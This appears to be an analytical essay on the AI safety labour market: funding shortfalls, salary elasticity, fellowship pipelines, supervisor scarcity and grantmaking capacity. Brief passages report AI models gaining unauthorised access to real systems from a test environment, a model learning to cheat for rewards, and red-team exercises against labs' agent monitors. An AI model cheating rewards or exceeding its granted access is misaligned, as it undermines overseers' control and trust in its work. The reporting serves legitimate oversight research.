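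Companies have some market incentive to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In the model, competition generally pushes these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little because it doesn't receive all the value its safety work creates for everyone further down the chain. This result is theoretical, and the paper doesn't estimate the size of the shortfall.

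Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, offers a way to estimate the shortfall for the gravest risk, human extinction. His simplest calculation multiplies three numbers. He supposes that 1 per cent more spending would cut the probability of extinction by 0.01 per cent of its value, that this probability is 1 per cent, and that an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. The product is

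0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

so it could be worth spending about 1.8 per cent of GDP. His fuller model gives 15.8 per cent with its standard assumptions and an average above 8 per cent when he varies them. At the $85,000 of GDP per American that Jones uses, even 1 per cent would be $850 a person each year.

The model's inputs are guesses, and the least reliable is the estimate of how effective spending is. If spending does little and the risk is low, the optimal amount in the model can be zero. Effectiveness depends partly on whether a larger budget brings in more researchers or only raises the pay of existing ones.

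### When extra money only raises pay

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, starts from a simple identity. If researchers are the only cost, then

E = N × w

where E is spending, N the number of researchers and w their average pay. If N can't change, all additional spending must go into w. Each employer that receives a grant can still hire more people, but only by taking them from another employer.

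Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in American survey data on wages. He found that government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially in fields close to defence. As Romer reports, federal research spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of GDP during the military build-up of 1980 to 1984, and Goolsbee's estimates suggest that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 per cent. Mining, civil and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such gain, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999).

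Goolsbee's explanation was that the supply of scientists responds only weakly to pay. He concluded that the usual estimates of the effect of research subsidies may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Forbes ASAP reported that "most" of the money had gone into salaries, but Goolsbee's own phrase, "a significant fraction", is safer to rely on.

An invented example shows how much depends on the elasticity. Suppose funders employ 600 safety researchers at $200,000 each and then double their budget from $120 million to $240 million. If the elasticity ε is the same at every level of pay, a rise in the budget from E₀ to E changes the number of researchers from N₀ to N according to

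N / N₀ = (E / E₀)^(ε / (1 + ε))

| After the budget doubles | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 689 | 1,045 |
| Average pay | $348,000 | $230,000 |
| Share of new money spent on raises for the original 600 | 74% | 15% |
| New money per extra researcher | $1.3 million | $270,000 |

With the low elasticity, the funders pay twice as much for 15 per cent more researchers. They can waste less by paying newcomers more without raising the salaries of the original staff, who may then look for better offers.

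Which column applies depends on how long the funders can wait. *Workforce Trends in Computer Science* (Bound and Morales, 2016), a review for the National Academies, describes the supply of scientists and engineers as probably inelastic in the short run, because more people must first finish degrees, and quite elastic over a longer period. The right-hand column may therefore be a better fit for a funder with a ten-year plan, and the left-hand column for one who needs results in two years.

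The supply of safety researchers may be more elastic than the supply of physicists was, mainly because the field is so small. A defence build-up increases demand for whole occupations. Safety research could double by attracting a small fraction of the engineers who already build AI, many of whom have most of the skills needed, even if the total number of AI engineers hardly changed.

People choosing a career also have better information about pay now. Romer had an assistant ask 60 leading American graduate programmes in science and engineering for details of what they sent applicants, and none gave their graduates' salaries. Students who don't know what a career pays can't respond to a pay rise. Today anyone can read the salary range in an Anthropic job advertisement.

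Employers can also recruit abroad. According to Romer, the number of US citizens earning American doctorates in science and engineering rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 a year between 1986 and 1995, while the number of foreigners earning them doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Anthropic says it sponsors visas, though it can't do so for every job or applicant.

Finally, some of the extra money can buy computing instead of labour. In Romer's figures, equipment made up only 5 to 7 per cent of university research spending, so the research depended almost entirely on people. Experiments on large models need far more equipment, and more computing can make the same researcher more productive.

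Competition from the labs works in the opposite direction. Goolsbee warned that government money would raise the wages paid even by companies that received none of it, and so reduce their own research. In AI, money from investors and customers similarly raises the wages that every university and non-profit must pay engineers. If a safety employer increases its offer, a lab can usually match it.

### Who moved in 2026

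Several well-known departures suggest that pay isn't enough to keep everyone. In February, Scripps News reported that Zoë Hitzig had left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had also resigned. The Decoder quotes Sharma as writing of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", and compares his exit with an earlier wave of safety researchers who left OpenAI because they thought it was putting revenue growth before responsible deployment.

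Companies can also disband whole safety teams, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team. The end of a team doesn't show how many of its members stopped doing safety research, since some may continue in another team or at a non-profit.

Coxon's resignation in September removed someone from capability research, since he worked on pre-training (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026). News reports presented it as a safety story because he accused the labs of gambling with people's lives, so it is easy to misclassify. Resignations like his can't establish which way people move on balance, because the news covers public letters but not engineers who quietly transfer from pre-training to a safety team.

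A much larger movement occurred inside Anthropic, which said in its statement of 31 August that it had temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort began in early April, after its security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic also rotated researchers out of pre-training and reinforcement learning into safeguards and security, but it does not say how many. Product teams stopped most work on new features.

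Fortune (2026) reported that the 150 engineers had moved to security work and did not mention the other two fields. According to the company, each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. If everyone returned after two or three months, the transfer amounted to 25 to 38 full-time equivalents over a year. The job site that carries the scaling team's advertisement lists Anthropic as having 5,001 to 10,000 employees, so the 150 people were at most about 3 per cent of the staff.

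The case shows that a company can redirect engineers within weeks when its managers insist and the new work is close to the old. The teams reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to sensitive systems, blocked outgoing internet traffic by default and retired old infrastructure. Product engineers already know such systems. Anthropic didn't have to find newcomers, attract them with higher pay or teach them how the company works, whereas a non-profit that wanted the same 150 people would have had to do all three.

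Anthropic also had capability staff do assurance work without moving them. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month and asked the staff who had built them to test and repair their own work. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments then in use, for problems that ranged from rewards a model could cheat to tasks that didn't work. The checks missed some problems, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors.

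Anthropic's spring effort was fast, but it overlooked tests run in other companies' environments. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from one such environment. Nearly all the engineers' work protected Anthropic's own systems, so the transfer is better evidence that a lab will act quickly on a threat to itself than that it will fund research that mostly benefits others. It also doesn't show that product engineers could become alignment researchers in a few weeks.

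### Does training safety researchers feed capability research?

If the same people can do both jobs, a programme that trains safety researchers may also train capability researchers. Critics say a trained researcher may take a safety job at a lab and later transfer to a product team, or may join a capability team straight away. At least two alumni of MATS, the fellowship programme, have worked on pre-training at Anthropic. Critics also argue that a respected safety team helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers and resist stricter regulation.

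Methods can spread between safety and capability work without anyone changing jobs, as training on human preferences did. Anthropic's repairs to its training environments probably also helped both kinds of work, since a model learns nothing useful from a broken task and learns bad habits from a reward it can cheat.

Simple arithmetic answers part of the charge about staff. Suppose there are S safety researchers and C capability researchers, and a programme adds a people to the safety side and b to the capability side. The ratio of safety to capability researchers improves whenever

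a / b > S / C

With 600 safety researchers and an assumed 6,000 capability researchers, the programme improves the ratio as long as it supplies more than one safety researcher for every ten capability researchers. A class of 110 could send 99 people into capability work and 11 into safety and still improve the ratio slightly. If some of the 99 would have joined a capability team anyway, the programme improves the ratio by more.

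This reply treats all researchers as equally influential, although one person with a good idea about training could matter more than dozens of others. It also assumes that the ratio is what counts, but someone who thinks the main danger is the speed of capability research will object to the 99 whatever happens on the safety side, and will want to know how much they speed that research up. The formula leaves out the effect of published methods, which reach every lab, including those that hired nobody from the programme.

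Defenders of lab jobs reply that some safety work can only be done inside a lab. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after staff noticed signs that it was learning to cheat for rewards. Outsiders would have seen only the finished model and might not have noticed the problem. Safety staff inside a lab can also raise doubts with the people who build the models and, if necessary, report misconduct from direct knowledge.

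How much safety teams achieve depends on whether managers act on their findings. The three days of training show that managers sometimes do, at a modest cost to the company. Sharma's letter suggests that even the head of a safety team can find the pressure hard to resist. For someone choosing a job, it matters whether the team has the authority to stop or delay something, and the job title doesn't show this.

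Data on where trained people go to work could settle more of this dispute than argument has. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes a survey from the third quarter of 2025 with 123 respondents from cohorts across the programme's history. Participation was voluntary, and engaged and successful alumni were overrepresented, so the survey probably missed people who drifted into other work. A proper test would track everyone who took part in the programme and record their employer, their team and what they would otherwise have done. It would also need a rule for classifying post-training engineers as safety or capability staff.

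## How do people enter AI safety work?

People usually enter safety research through a fellowship, a paid and mentored placement lasting weeks or months. Courses and part-time projects prepare people for fellowships, and fellowships are meant to lead to jobs. In 2026 the research programmes expect to train several times as many people as the field's known growth could employ, yet they report that about four in five of their alumni stay in the field.

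### From a first course to a job

*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (Kairos and Constellation, 2026) describes an established path into technical research for someone such as a software engineer who has read about the risks of AI. The path goes through four programmes (BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR and MATS) to a junior research post. Kairos and Constellation both run training programmes.

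She would start with an introductory course, such as one of BlueDot's, which take 25 to 40 hours and can be done in one intensive week or spread over several. BlueDot claims that 25 per cent of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. If that rate held for all of its more than 10,000 alumni, about 2,500 people would have found such roles, more than twice McAleese's count of the whole field. Probably many of the roles are outside the field as he defined it, or the rate applies only to some courses.

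The next step is a technical bootcamp. ARENA taught 26 people in London between 25 May and 26 June 2026, and its January and February course had 29. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) reports that ARENA pays for travel, accommodation and meals, and asks applicants to know Python and some basic mathematics. The curriculum is public, so anyone ARENA turns down can work through the same material alone. OAISI (2026), a group in Oxford, runs a shorter, two-week bootcamp.

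She could then join SPAR without giving up her job, because it offers part-time research projects under a mentor. These projects are usually unpaid, but they give her research to show when she applies for a full-time fellowship.

| Step | Programme | Length | Support | Size or acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course | BlueDot | 25–40 hours | None | Over 10,000 alumni |
| Bootcamp | ARENA | 4–5 weeks | Travel, housing, meals | 26 people in summer 2026 |
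| Part-time project | SPAR | Part-time | Usually none | About 20% at programmes of this kind |
| Fellowship | MATS | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, housing, meals | 126 offers in summer 2026, 5.7% |
| Fellowship | Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | 3–10% at programmes of this kind |
| Fellowship | Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About 1.6% |

The MATS terms come from its announcement for the winter 2027 class. The Astra terms and the other acceptance rates come from Larkin, who took the rates from a roadmap on the forum LessWrong. The Anthropic stipend comes from *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial summary, and works out at about $16,700 a month, more than two and a half times what MATS pays in cash.

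An unsigned analysis of MATS applications, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, covers the summer 2026 intake. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed a first screen by a language model. Of those, 804 advanced based on scores for research experience, technical skill and soft skills, and then applied to particular mentors. The mentors gave 519 of them a work test or an interview and ranked 189, and MATS made 126 offers.

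Applying takes a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application: 4 on the general form, 13 on applications to individual mentors, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. If all 2,203 summer applicants had spent 4 hours on the form, and the 804 who applied to mentors had spent another 13 hours on those applications, the total would be over 19,000 hours, or about 150 hours per offer.

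The selection is also imprecise. In *MATS fellow selection* (2026), application information explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the class. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. Some of this weakness is expected, because mentors rate only the people they admitted, who differ less from one another than the applicants did. But MATS probably rejects many people who would have done about as well as those it accepts.

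Competition for places has grown. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, or about 7 per cent in 2025 if only people who completed every stage count as applicants. An April 2026 review of the field's hiring needs put acceptance below 3 per cent at many fellowships, based on its author's then unpublished research. It also reported that many programmes fill fewer places than they have. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* gives another fellowship's estimate of its rate as 3.5 per cent.

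An applicant's chance of getting in somewhere is higher than any of these rates. If the decisions were independent, eight applications with a 5 per cent chance each would give her a 34 per cent chance of at least one offer. The true chance is lower because the reasons one programme rejects her may also lead others to reject her.

A fellowship often leads to another temporary position. MATS says that over 80 per cent of its fellows receive an extension of 6 to 12 months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month. It also has a residency for up to 30 researchers a year who have their own research plans. According to Larkin, the residency lasts 6 to 24 months and pays salaries of $155,000 to $285,000.

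Few people seem to take every step of this path. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. He found 13 direct moves between MATS and SPAR, 9 between MATS and AI Safety Camp, another part-time programme, and 7 between MATS and ARENA. Even if each move was by a different person, that is only 13 per cent of the MATS group. Clay notes that people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles, so the real share is higher. Still, the fellowships seem to recruit many people who skipped the earlier programmes.

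### Governance and mid-career routes

Governance work has its own fellowships. GovAI, a research centre, offers summer fellowships in London and Washington. The Horizon Fellowship prepares people for American policy jobs, and Talos does the same for Europe. GovAI reports that in 2025 alumni of its programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the AI Security Institute, among others. Research fellowships also take people interested in policy. In the MATS analysis, 17 of the 445 people who chose the policy and strategy track (3.8 per cent) received an offer, though applicants could choose several tracks.

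Governance jobs have requirements that a good research record doesn't satisfy. The employer may need someone who lives in Washington or Brussels, has the right citizenship or can get a security clearance. Some government posts also require a law or policy degree.

Someone with twenty years in another profession may gain little from a programme designed for recent graduates. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* pay people $20,000 to $200,000 while they work full-time on moving into AI safety or biosecurity. Larkin lists two newer routes, the paid M3 fellowship for senior security professionals and a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders.

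The job search can be hard even for people with long careers. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field. One went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. An employer reported 670 applications for one special-projects post. Most of the 18 came forward after reading the interviewers' earlier article on the subject, so people with frustrating experiences may be overrepresented. Employers also complained, including about candidates who couldn't discuss the experience on their résumés.

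### Do four in five alumni stay?

MATS said in its call for summer 2026 applicants that about 80 per cent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. It now gives 75 per cent for alumni from before 2026. Clay's figure for all nine fellowships he studied was about 80 per cent, but it is only partly independent of the MATS figures because MATS alumni make up a third of his profiles.

Clay's sample includes only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who returned to ordinary software work has less reason to mention it than someone who wants a safety job. If half of all alumni mentioned it, and 80 per cent of those alumni had stayed in the field but only 40 per cent of the rest had, the true rate would be 60 per cent. The sample also includes people still on a fellowship, who may have been counted as working in the field. The MATS alumni survey has a similar bias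 because it over-represents successful alumni.

It is also unclear what counts as staying. Clay had no formal definition and told a reader that he had been "eyeballing it a bit". He estimated separately that 4.5 per cent of the fellows, about 30 people, were at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Other cases are harder to classify. *Alumni outcomes*, from the Cambridge fellowship ERA, features a former fellow who now works on AI governance at Microsoft. She has stayed if staying depends on the subject of the work, but perhaps not if it requires an employer that exists to reduce AI risk.

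Even a correct figure wouldn't measure the programmes' effect. Programmes choose people who already want to work in safety and have the skills for it, so some fellows would have entered the field anyway. If 80 of every 100 fellows end up in the field and 50 would have done so without the fellowship, the programme added 30 people.

No AI safety talent programme seems to have measured whether it changes who enters the field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist new to the field, found that none had published results for a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims. MATS could reasonably compare its summer 2026 fellows with the 63 people on that year's summer waiting list, whom mentors had ranked just below those with offers. If nearly the same share of both groups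 were working in safety two years later, the fellowship would have made little difference to who entered the field, though it might still have made the fellows better at their jobs.

### More fellows than posts

According to Kairos and Constellation, about 20 research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. The April review repeats this range, which comes from an unpublished projection that combines public and private information with actual data up to late 2024.

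If the field had 1,100 full-time equivalents and grew by 21 to 30 per cent a year, it would add 231 to 330 posts, or one for every six to eleven fellows. If 80 per cent of the fellows stayed, 1,600 to 2,000 people would need those posts, or about five to nine people per post.

Some fellows can replace people who leave, but if a tenth of the field left each year, that would open only another 110 posts, which isn't enough to close the gap. The gap would narrow more if the field has been undercounted, as discussed earlier. In an interview published by BlueDot in October 2026, its co-founder Dewi Erwan spoke of "something like two to three thousand people" working full time on making AI go well. At the same growth rates, a field of that size would add 420 to 900 posts a year. The field would already need more than 5,300 workers to absorb 1,600 people through growth of 30 per cent.

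The total of 2,000 to 2,500 also counts some people more than once. Of Clay's fellows, 21.5 per cent had done at least one other fellowship. If each of them had done exactly two and everyone else one, 2,000 to 2,500 places would have gone to about 1,650 to 2,060 people. The overcount within a single year must be smaller, since many people do their two fellowships in different years. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* uses the term "fellowship hopping" for moving from one programme to the next, and says that most people who do it are applying for jobs at the same time.

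The mix of programmes probably explains more. The projection includes SPAR and AI Safety Camp, whose participants can keep a job or continue a degree and may not be looking for a safety post that year. Clay chose nine programmes that he thought could lead straight to a job, so his 80 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole 2,000 to 2,500. The figure is also based on people who finished when there were fewer fellows. MATS trained 446 people in its first four years, while a single class now has about 120.

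Temporary posts account for some of the rest. If 80 per cent of a class of 120 get an extension, 96 people remain in paid safety work for another 6 to 12 months. They count as having stayed, although no organisation has created a lasting job for them. McAleese listed only 20 FTEs for MATS, too few to include a group of that size.

Together, these explanations could remove the conflict, as an example with invented shares shows. Suppose 40 per cent of 2,250 fellows are in part-time programmes and aren't seeking a post, which leaves 1,350. If a tenth of these go on to another fellowship, 1,215 remain, and if 80 per cent of those stay in the field, 972 remain. If a quarter of those are on extensions or short grants, about 730 need a lasting job. A field of 2,500 people that grew by 25 per cent and replaced 5 per cent of its staff would have 750 openings. There are enough openings for the fellows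 only if all these assumptions hold, and even then about 20 are left for people who never did a fellowship. If the field's size is closer to McAleese's count, most of this year's fellows won't find a lasting safety job soon, regardless of how many earlier fellows did.

### The cost of a placement

Only one of the 17 audited programmes publishes a full cost per outcome. BlueDot reports $5.3 million for 84 transition grants, an average of about $63,000 each. But this is a cost per grant, and some recipients may not find a job in the field.

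A lower limit for MATS follows from what it offers each fellow. The advertised stipend of $19,200 and computing budget of $24,000 add up to $43,200, before housing, food, travel and staff. The cost C of a fellowship has to be divided by the difference it makes:

cost per additional worker = C / (p₁ − p₀)

where p₁ is the share of fellows who end up in the field and p₀ the share who would have done so without the programme. If p₁ is 75 per cent and nobody would have entered otherwise, each additional worker costs at least $57,600. If half of those who stay would have entered anyway, the cost doubles to $115,200. A funder can look up C in the accounts, but p₀ is the number that no programme has measured.

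### Too many researchers?

Clay argued in 2025 that the field mainly trains researchers, although it needs other people more. He knew of over 20 full-time fellowships, of which only three were for non-researchers. Most programmes accept only applicants who are exceptionally good at research. Many people who now run organisations or do advocacy entered the field through these programmes, so their current work may rely on their second-best skill. Someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might have been excellent at government work, but may conclude from the rejection that the field has no use for her. Clay also thought that employers looking for managers would favour a former MATS fellow over an experienced manager from outside the field, because the fellowship looks like proof of commitment.

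Kairos and Constellation made a similar case in 2026. They counted about seven programmes for non-research work, with around 300 fellows a year. They reported that a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy often attracts hundreds of applicants, of whom five or fewer are qualified. Their evidence is mostly private conversations and hiring experience, and they were launching a programme for non-research staff, the Generator Residency, with 15 to 30 places. But both organisations have long worked mainly on training researchers, so they have little reason to invent a shortage of other staff.

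A reader with long hiring experience gave the best reply to Clay, saying they would choose the former MATS fellow for the management job. The reader had taught technical people to manage adequately, but could not teach a manager enough technical understanding to set good priorities. This is a good argument about jobs that involve choosing between research projects, but it doesn't apply to running events or managing accounts. Kairos and Constellation say employers can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field.

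People disagree on how long an outsider needs to learn about AI safety. Several participants in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs in weeks, but that the judgement and contacts needed for senior roles take years to build. If they are right, employers who insist on prior AI safety experience are asking for the qualification that is easiest to gain later. MATS has since added a track for founders and field-builders. OAISI planned a generalist version of its bootcamp for 2026 but dropped it.

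### Is the advice to switch careers sound?

Career advisers such as the charity 80,000 Hours encourage people to move into AI safety. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* (MacKinlay, 2025) argues that nobody has the data to tell whether this advice does more good than harm. Its example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who donates part of her income and is considering taking six months off to look for a safety job.

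In simplified form, the attempt is worthwhile for her if her chance of success per application, p, satisfies

p > c / (r × V)

where c is what the search costs her per year, r the number of applications she makes per year, and V the present value to her of getting the job, including the good she expects to do in it. Suppose c is $60,000, r is 24 and V is $400,000. The threshold is then about 0.6 per cent. With twelve applications in six months at that threshold, she has a 7 per cent chance of finding a job. So a person who greatly values working on AI safety can rationally make an attempt that will fail 93 times in a hundred.

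For the field as a whole, hiring Alice adds only the amount by which she does the job better than the next candidate would have. If she isn't hired, the field loses the donations she stopped making during her search. Attracting more applicants is worthwhile as long as the expected improvement in the people hired exceeds such losses.

The value of extra applicants depends on how much the best candidates differ from the merely good ones. If they differ little, extra applicants soon stop being useful. If a few people are many times as productive as the rest, it can be worth searching through thousands to find them. Even then, too many people may apply: in one of MacKinlay's examples with very unequal talent, the best number of applicants for the field is about 11,600, but individual incentives would attract over 178,000. These figures come from assumed inputs, and he acknowledges that the real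 distribution of talent is unknown. He also assumes that employers can see exactly how good each candidate is. If selection is as noisy as it was at MATS, a larger pool is less useful than his model implies, because employers will miss some of the best people in it.

MacKinlay asked organisations such as 80,000 Hours and MATS for corrections, but the few replies under his post didn't dispute his main claim. One reader pointed out that moving to AI safety is a different choice for someone who currently donates to animal welfare, since it would take money from one cause and add work to another. MacKinlay agreed that his model did not address such comparisons.

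The usual advice to apply despite low acceptance rates is easier to defend than advice to resign. Applying in the evenings takes some hours, and MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times before. Going six months without a salary is a much larger sacrifice, especially for someone with a family. MacKinlay therefore suggests applying for a few jobs before leaving the current one. He also suggests applying for a transition grant and treating a refusal as a reason not to quit. He considers the problem less serious for people early in their careers, who give up less by trying.

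## What limits how fast the field can take people in?

AI safety employers say they can't find enough people, yet they and the fellowships reject most applicants. This can happen because employers mostly lack experienced people who can work without supervision, while most applicants are beginners who need it. Training beginners takes up the time of those same experienced people, so the number of supervisors limits how fast the field can grow, unless it recruits experienced people from other fields or accepts more failed hires.

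### A shortage alongside rejections

Beth Barnes, chief executive of the model-testing non-profit METR, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR had the money to grow but not the staff (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. A Chinese account of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), adds that Barnes would like the team to be many times larger. It also quotes METR researcher Neev Parikh as saying that the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study.

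METR has hardly grown in the past year. McAleese listed it with 31 full-time equivalents in 2025, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* called it a 30-person organisation in spring 2026. Its pay is already high. METR offered $250,000 to $450,000 in a March advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, and $286,000 to $503,000 in an August one, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. These are different jobs, so the higher range isn't necessarily a pay rise. METR's salaries are close to those at the labs, but it offers no equity.

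Until recently, METR was short of money too. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) told donors that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By mid-August, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of about $71 million over six months. That would pay all 35 employees the top advertised salary for four years, though METR also has other costs. METR was already short of people in 2024, when it said that its main bottleneck in testing whether AI can do AI research was finding staff with substantial experience of such research.

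A staff member at another AI safety employer, by contrast, wrote on an online forum that a recent hiring round had brought a flood of qualified candidates, and that the organisation had to turn down people with exceptional talent and persistence. The staff member also looked forward to future funding, so the organisation may have been unable to afford more people. METR can therefore be short of talent while an organisation with less money or easier jobs to fill is not.

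### Why a shortage makes employers choosier

MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that a shortage of senior people is a major bottleneck for technical organisations. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, and an organisation that grows too fast overwhelms its senior staff. Employers therefore look for people who can set their own research agenda and contribute right away, even when they have the money to hire others.

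A simple calculation shows why a lack of supervisors leads to more rejections. If a successful hire is worth G to the employer and a failed one costs L, hiring someone with a chance p of success pays when

p > L / (G + L)

Suppose an employer gains $1 million from a successful hire (G) and loses $250,000, mostly salary, on a failed one (L). It should then hire anyone with more than a 20 per cent chance of success. If supervisors become so scarce that the time they lose on a failed hire is worth another $750,000, L rises to $1 million and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. The employer now rejects an applicant with a 40 per cent chance, although it has as many vacancies as before.

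The fear of failed hires also explains why employers rely on personal references. The people MATS interviewed trusted a recommendation from a colleague who had worked with the candidate more than credentials, interviews or publications. Ordinary academic references told them little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". This favours former fellows, whose mentors are often well known in the field. An engineer with fifteen years' experience may be the better candidate but be at a disadvantage because employers don't know her former manager.

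Employers can also test people directly. METR's *Careers* describes a process that may include a coding screen, paid take-home tests, several interviews and a paid in-person trial of about two days. A trial that short can show how someone writes code, but is unlikely to show whether they can run a project alone for a year. Some of the employers MATS interviewed found even a three-month fellowship too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

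The skill employers found most essential and hardest to teach was research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. Most current demand is for people who can quickly run experiments within an existing research programme, but most of the technical organisations expected people who open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. In governance, the main gap was knowledge of policy combined with experience inside government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how policy gets made, and reading alone teaches little of this.

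Frontier labs also need engineers who can build safety measures into products. A change that reduces harmful answers mustn't make the model worse at coding or following instructions. This work takes years of industry experience, and outsiders can't practise it, so the labs mostly fill these jobs with their existing engineers.

MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and it held fewer interviews on governance than on technical work. MATS also has a stake in the subject, since it asks readers for donations and recommends things a fellowship could supply, such as standard evaluations written by mentors. But the report's main finding is more believable because it is inconvenient for an organisation that trains junior researchers. When a reader asked whether the predictions in its 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked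 but thought they were right in direction.

### Managers, founders and grantmakers

Part of supervision is ordinary management, such as planning a project and noticing when someone is stuck. A good research manager can do this without being an outstanding researcher, which leaves senior scientists more time to judge the science. But research managers are hard to find, so many senior scientists do both jobs.

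The shortage of operations staff limits hiring in a similar way. A small group that doubles in size needs someone to organise its recruitment, budgets and contracts. Without a head of operations, it may have to postpone several research hires. Employers often have to choose between junior candidates who are committed to AI safety and experienced managers who have little interest in AI risk. The programmes that train field-builders lead to perhaps five to ten hires a year.

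New organisations can create jobs without overloading existing ones, provided enough people want to found them. Leading a small safety non-profit is riskier than working as a researcher, and often brings no better pay or higher standing. Incubators, which help founders get started, also tend to want the credibility that people in this field earn through research, so they may overlook good founders from other professions. But there is no solid evidence that founders are scarce. At a rough guess, a few dozen organisations start each year, and the incubators don't seem to publish whether they struggle to find good candidates.

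There is better evidence on grantmaking capacity. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide work on AI safety grants. Together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total were $300 million, each would be responsible for $5 million to $10 million on average. Hazell says the teams are so short of time that they often leave promising opportunities unfunded. Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving has also written that when the funder leaves useful work undone, the reason is often a lack of capacity.

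Coefficient Giving has struggled to fill grantmaking jobs. Some critics complain that policy grantmakers have too little experience of advocacy. One grantmaker answers that experienced safety people are usually more useful where they are, and that feedback in policy work is so slow and unclear that even advocates learn little about what works. If a senior researcher becomes a grantmaker, the field may also lose a supervisor. Still, Longview Philanthropy went from 4 to 10 grantmakers in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled its staff in the same time. Even if the world needed 100 more grantmakers, recruiting them would be a small problem compared with finding thousands of research supervisors.

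### Access to models and computing

Outside evaluators also need the labs' cooperation. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and the computing power to run them.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, someone from METR and someone from Redwood Research, another non-profit, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. METR couldn't carry out fifty such reviews by hiring fifty junior people, because a lab has to give each reviewer access to sensitive systems and the reviewer has to work with little guidance.

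Access is often brief, too. According to Founders Pledge (2026), an American executive order of June 2026 provides for developers to give government agencies up to 30 days to test a new model's cyber capabilities before release. No agency can recruit and train a team in that time, so it must already have experienced staff.

For researchers who study openly available models, the limit is computing, which money can buy.

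### Would large new donations help?

There is no complete public account of what the world spends on AI safety. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made $140 million in grants in 2025, and Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money. The British AI Security Institute started with a budget of about $125 million. A forum commenter who cited both figures thought total spending, including the labs' own, could plausibly exceed $1 billion. That is a guess, because the labs' spending is the hardest part to estimate.

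Philanthropic funding alone is large for such a small field. McAleese listed 469 full-time-equivalent technical staff outside the three largest labs and the British institute. Coefficient Giving's technical grants would come to about $300,000 for each of them, although the grants also pay for training and computing.

Much more money may follow from Anthropic's recent stock-market listing, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) calls a blockbuster. People in the field had expected such a listing to bring in more money than the existing grantmakers could handle. METR would receive little of it directly, because it doesn't accept money from frontier AI companies or their employees.

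If donors doubled a $300 million budget, the same grantmakers could spend it by making larger grants instead of more grants. But larger grants would mostly go to established organisations, which often lack supervisors more than money. Once these organisations had hired as many juniors as their senior staff could supervise, supervision would limit further hiring, rather than money.

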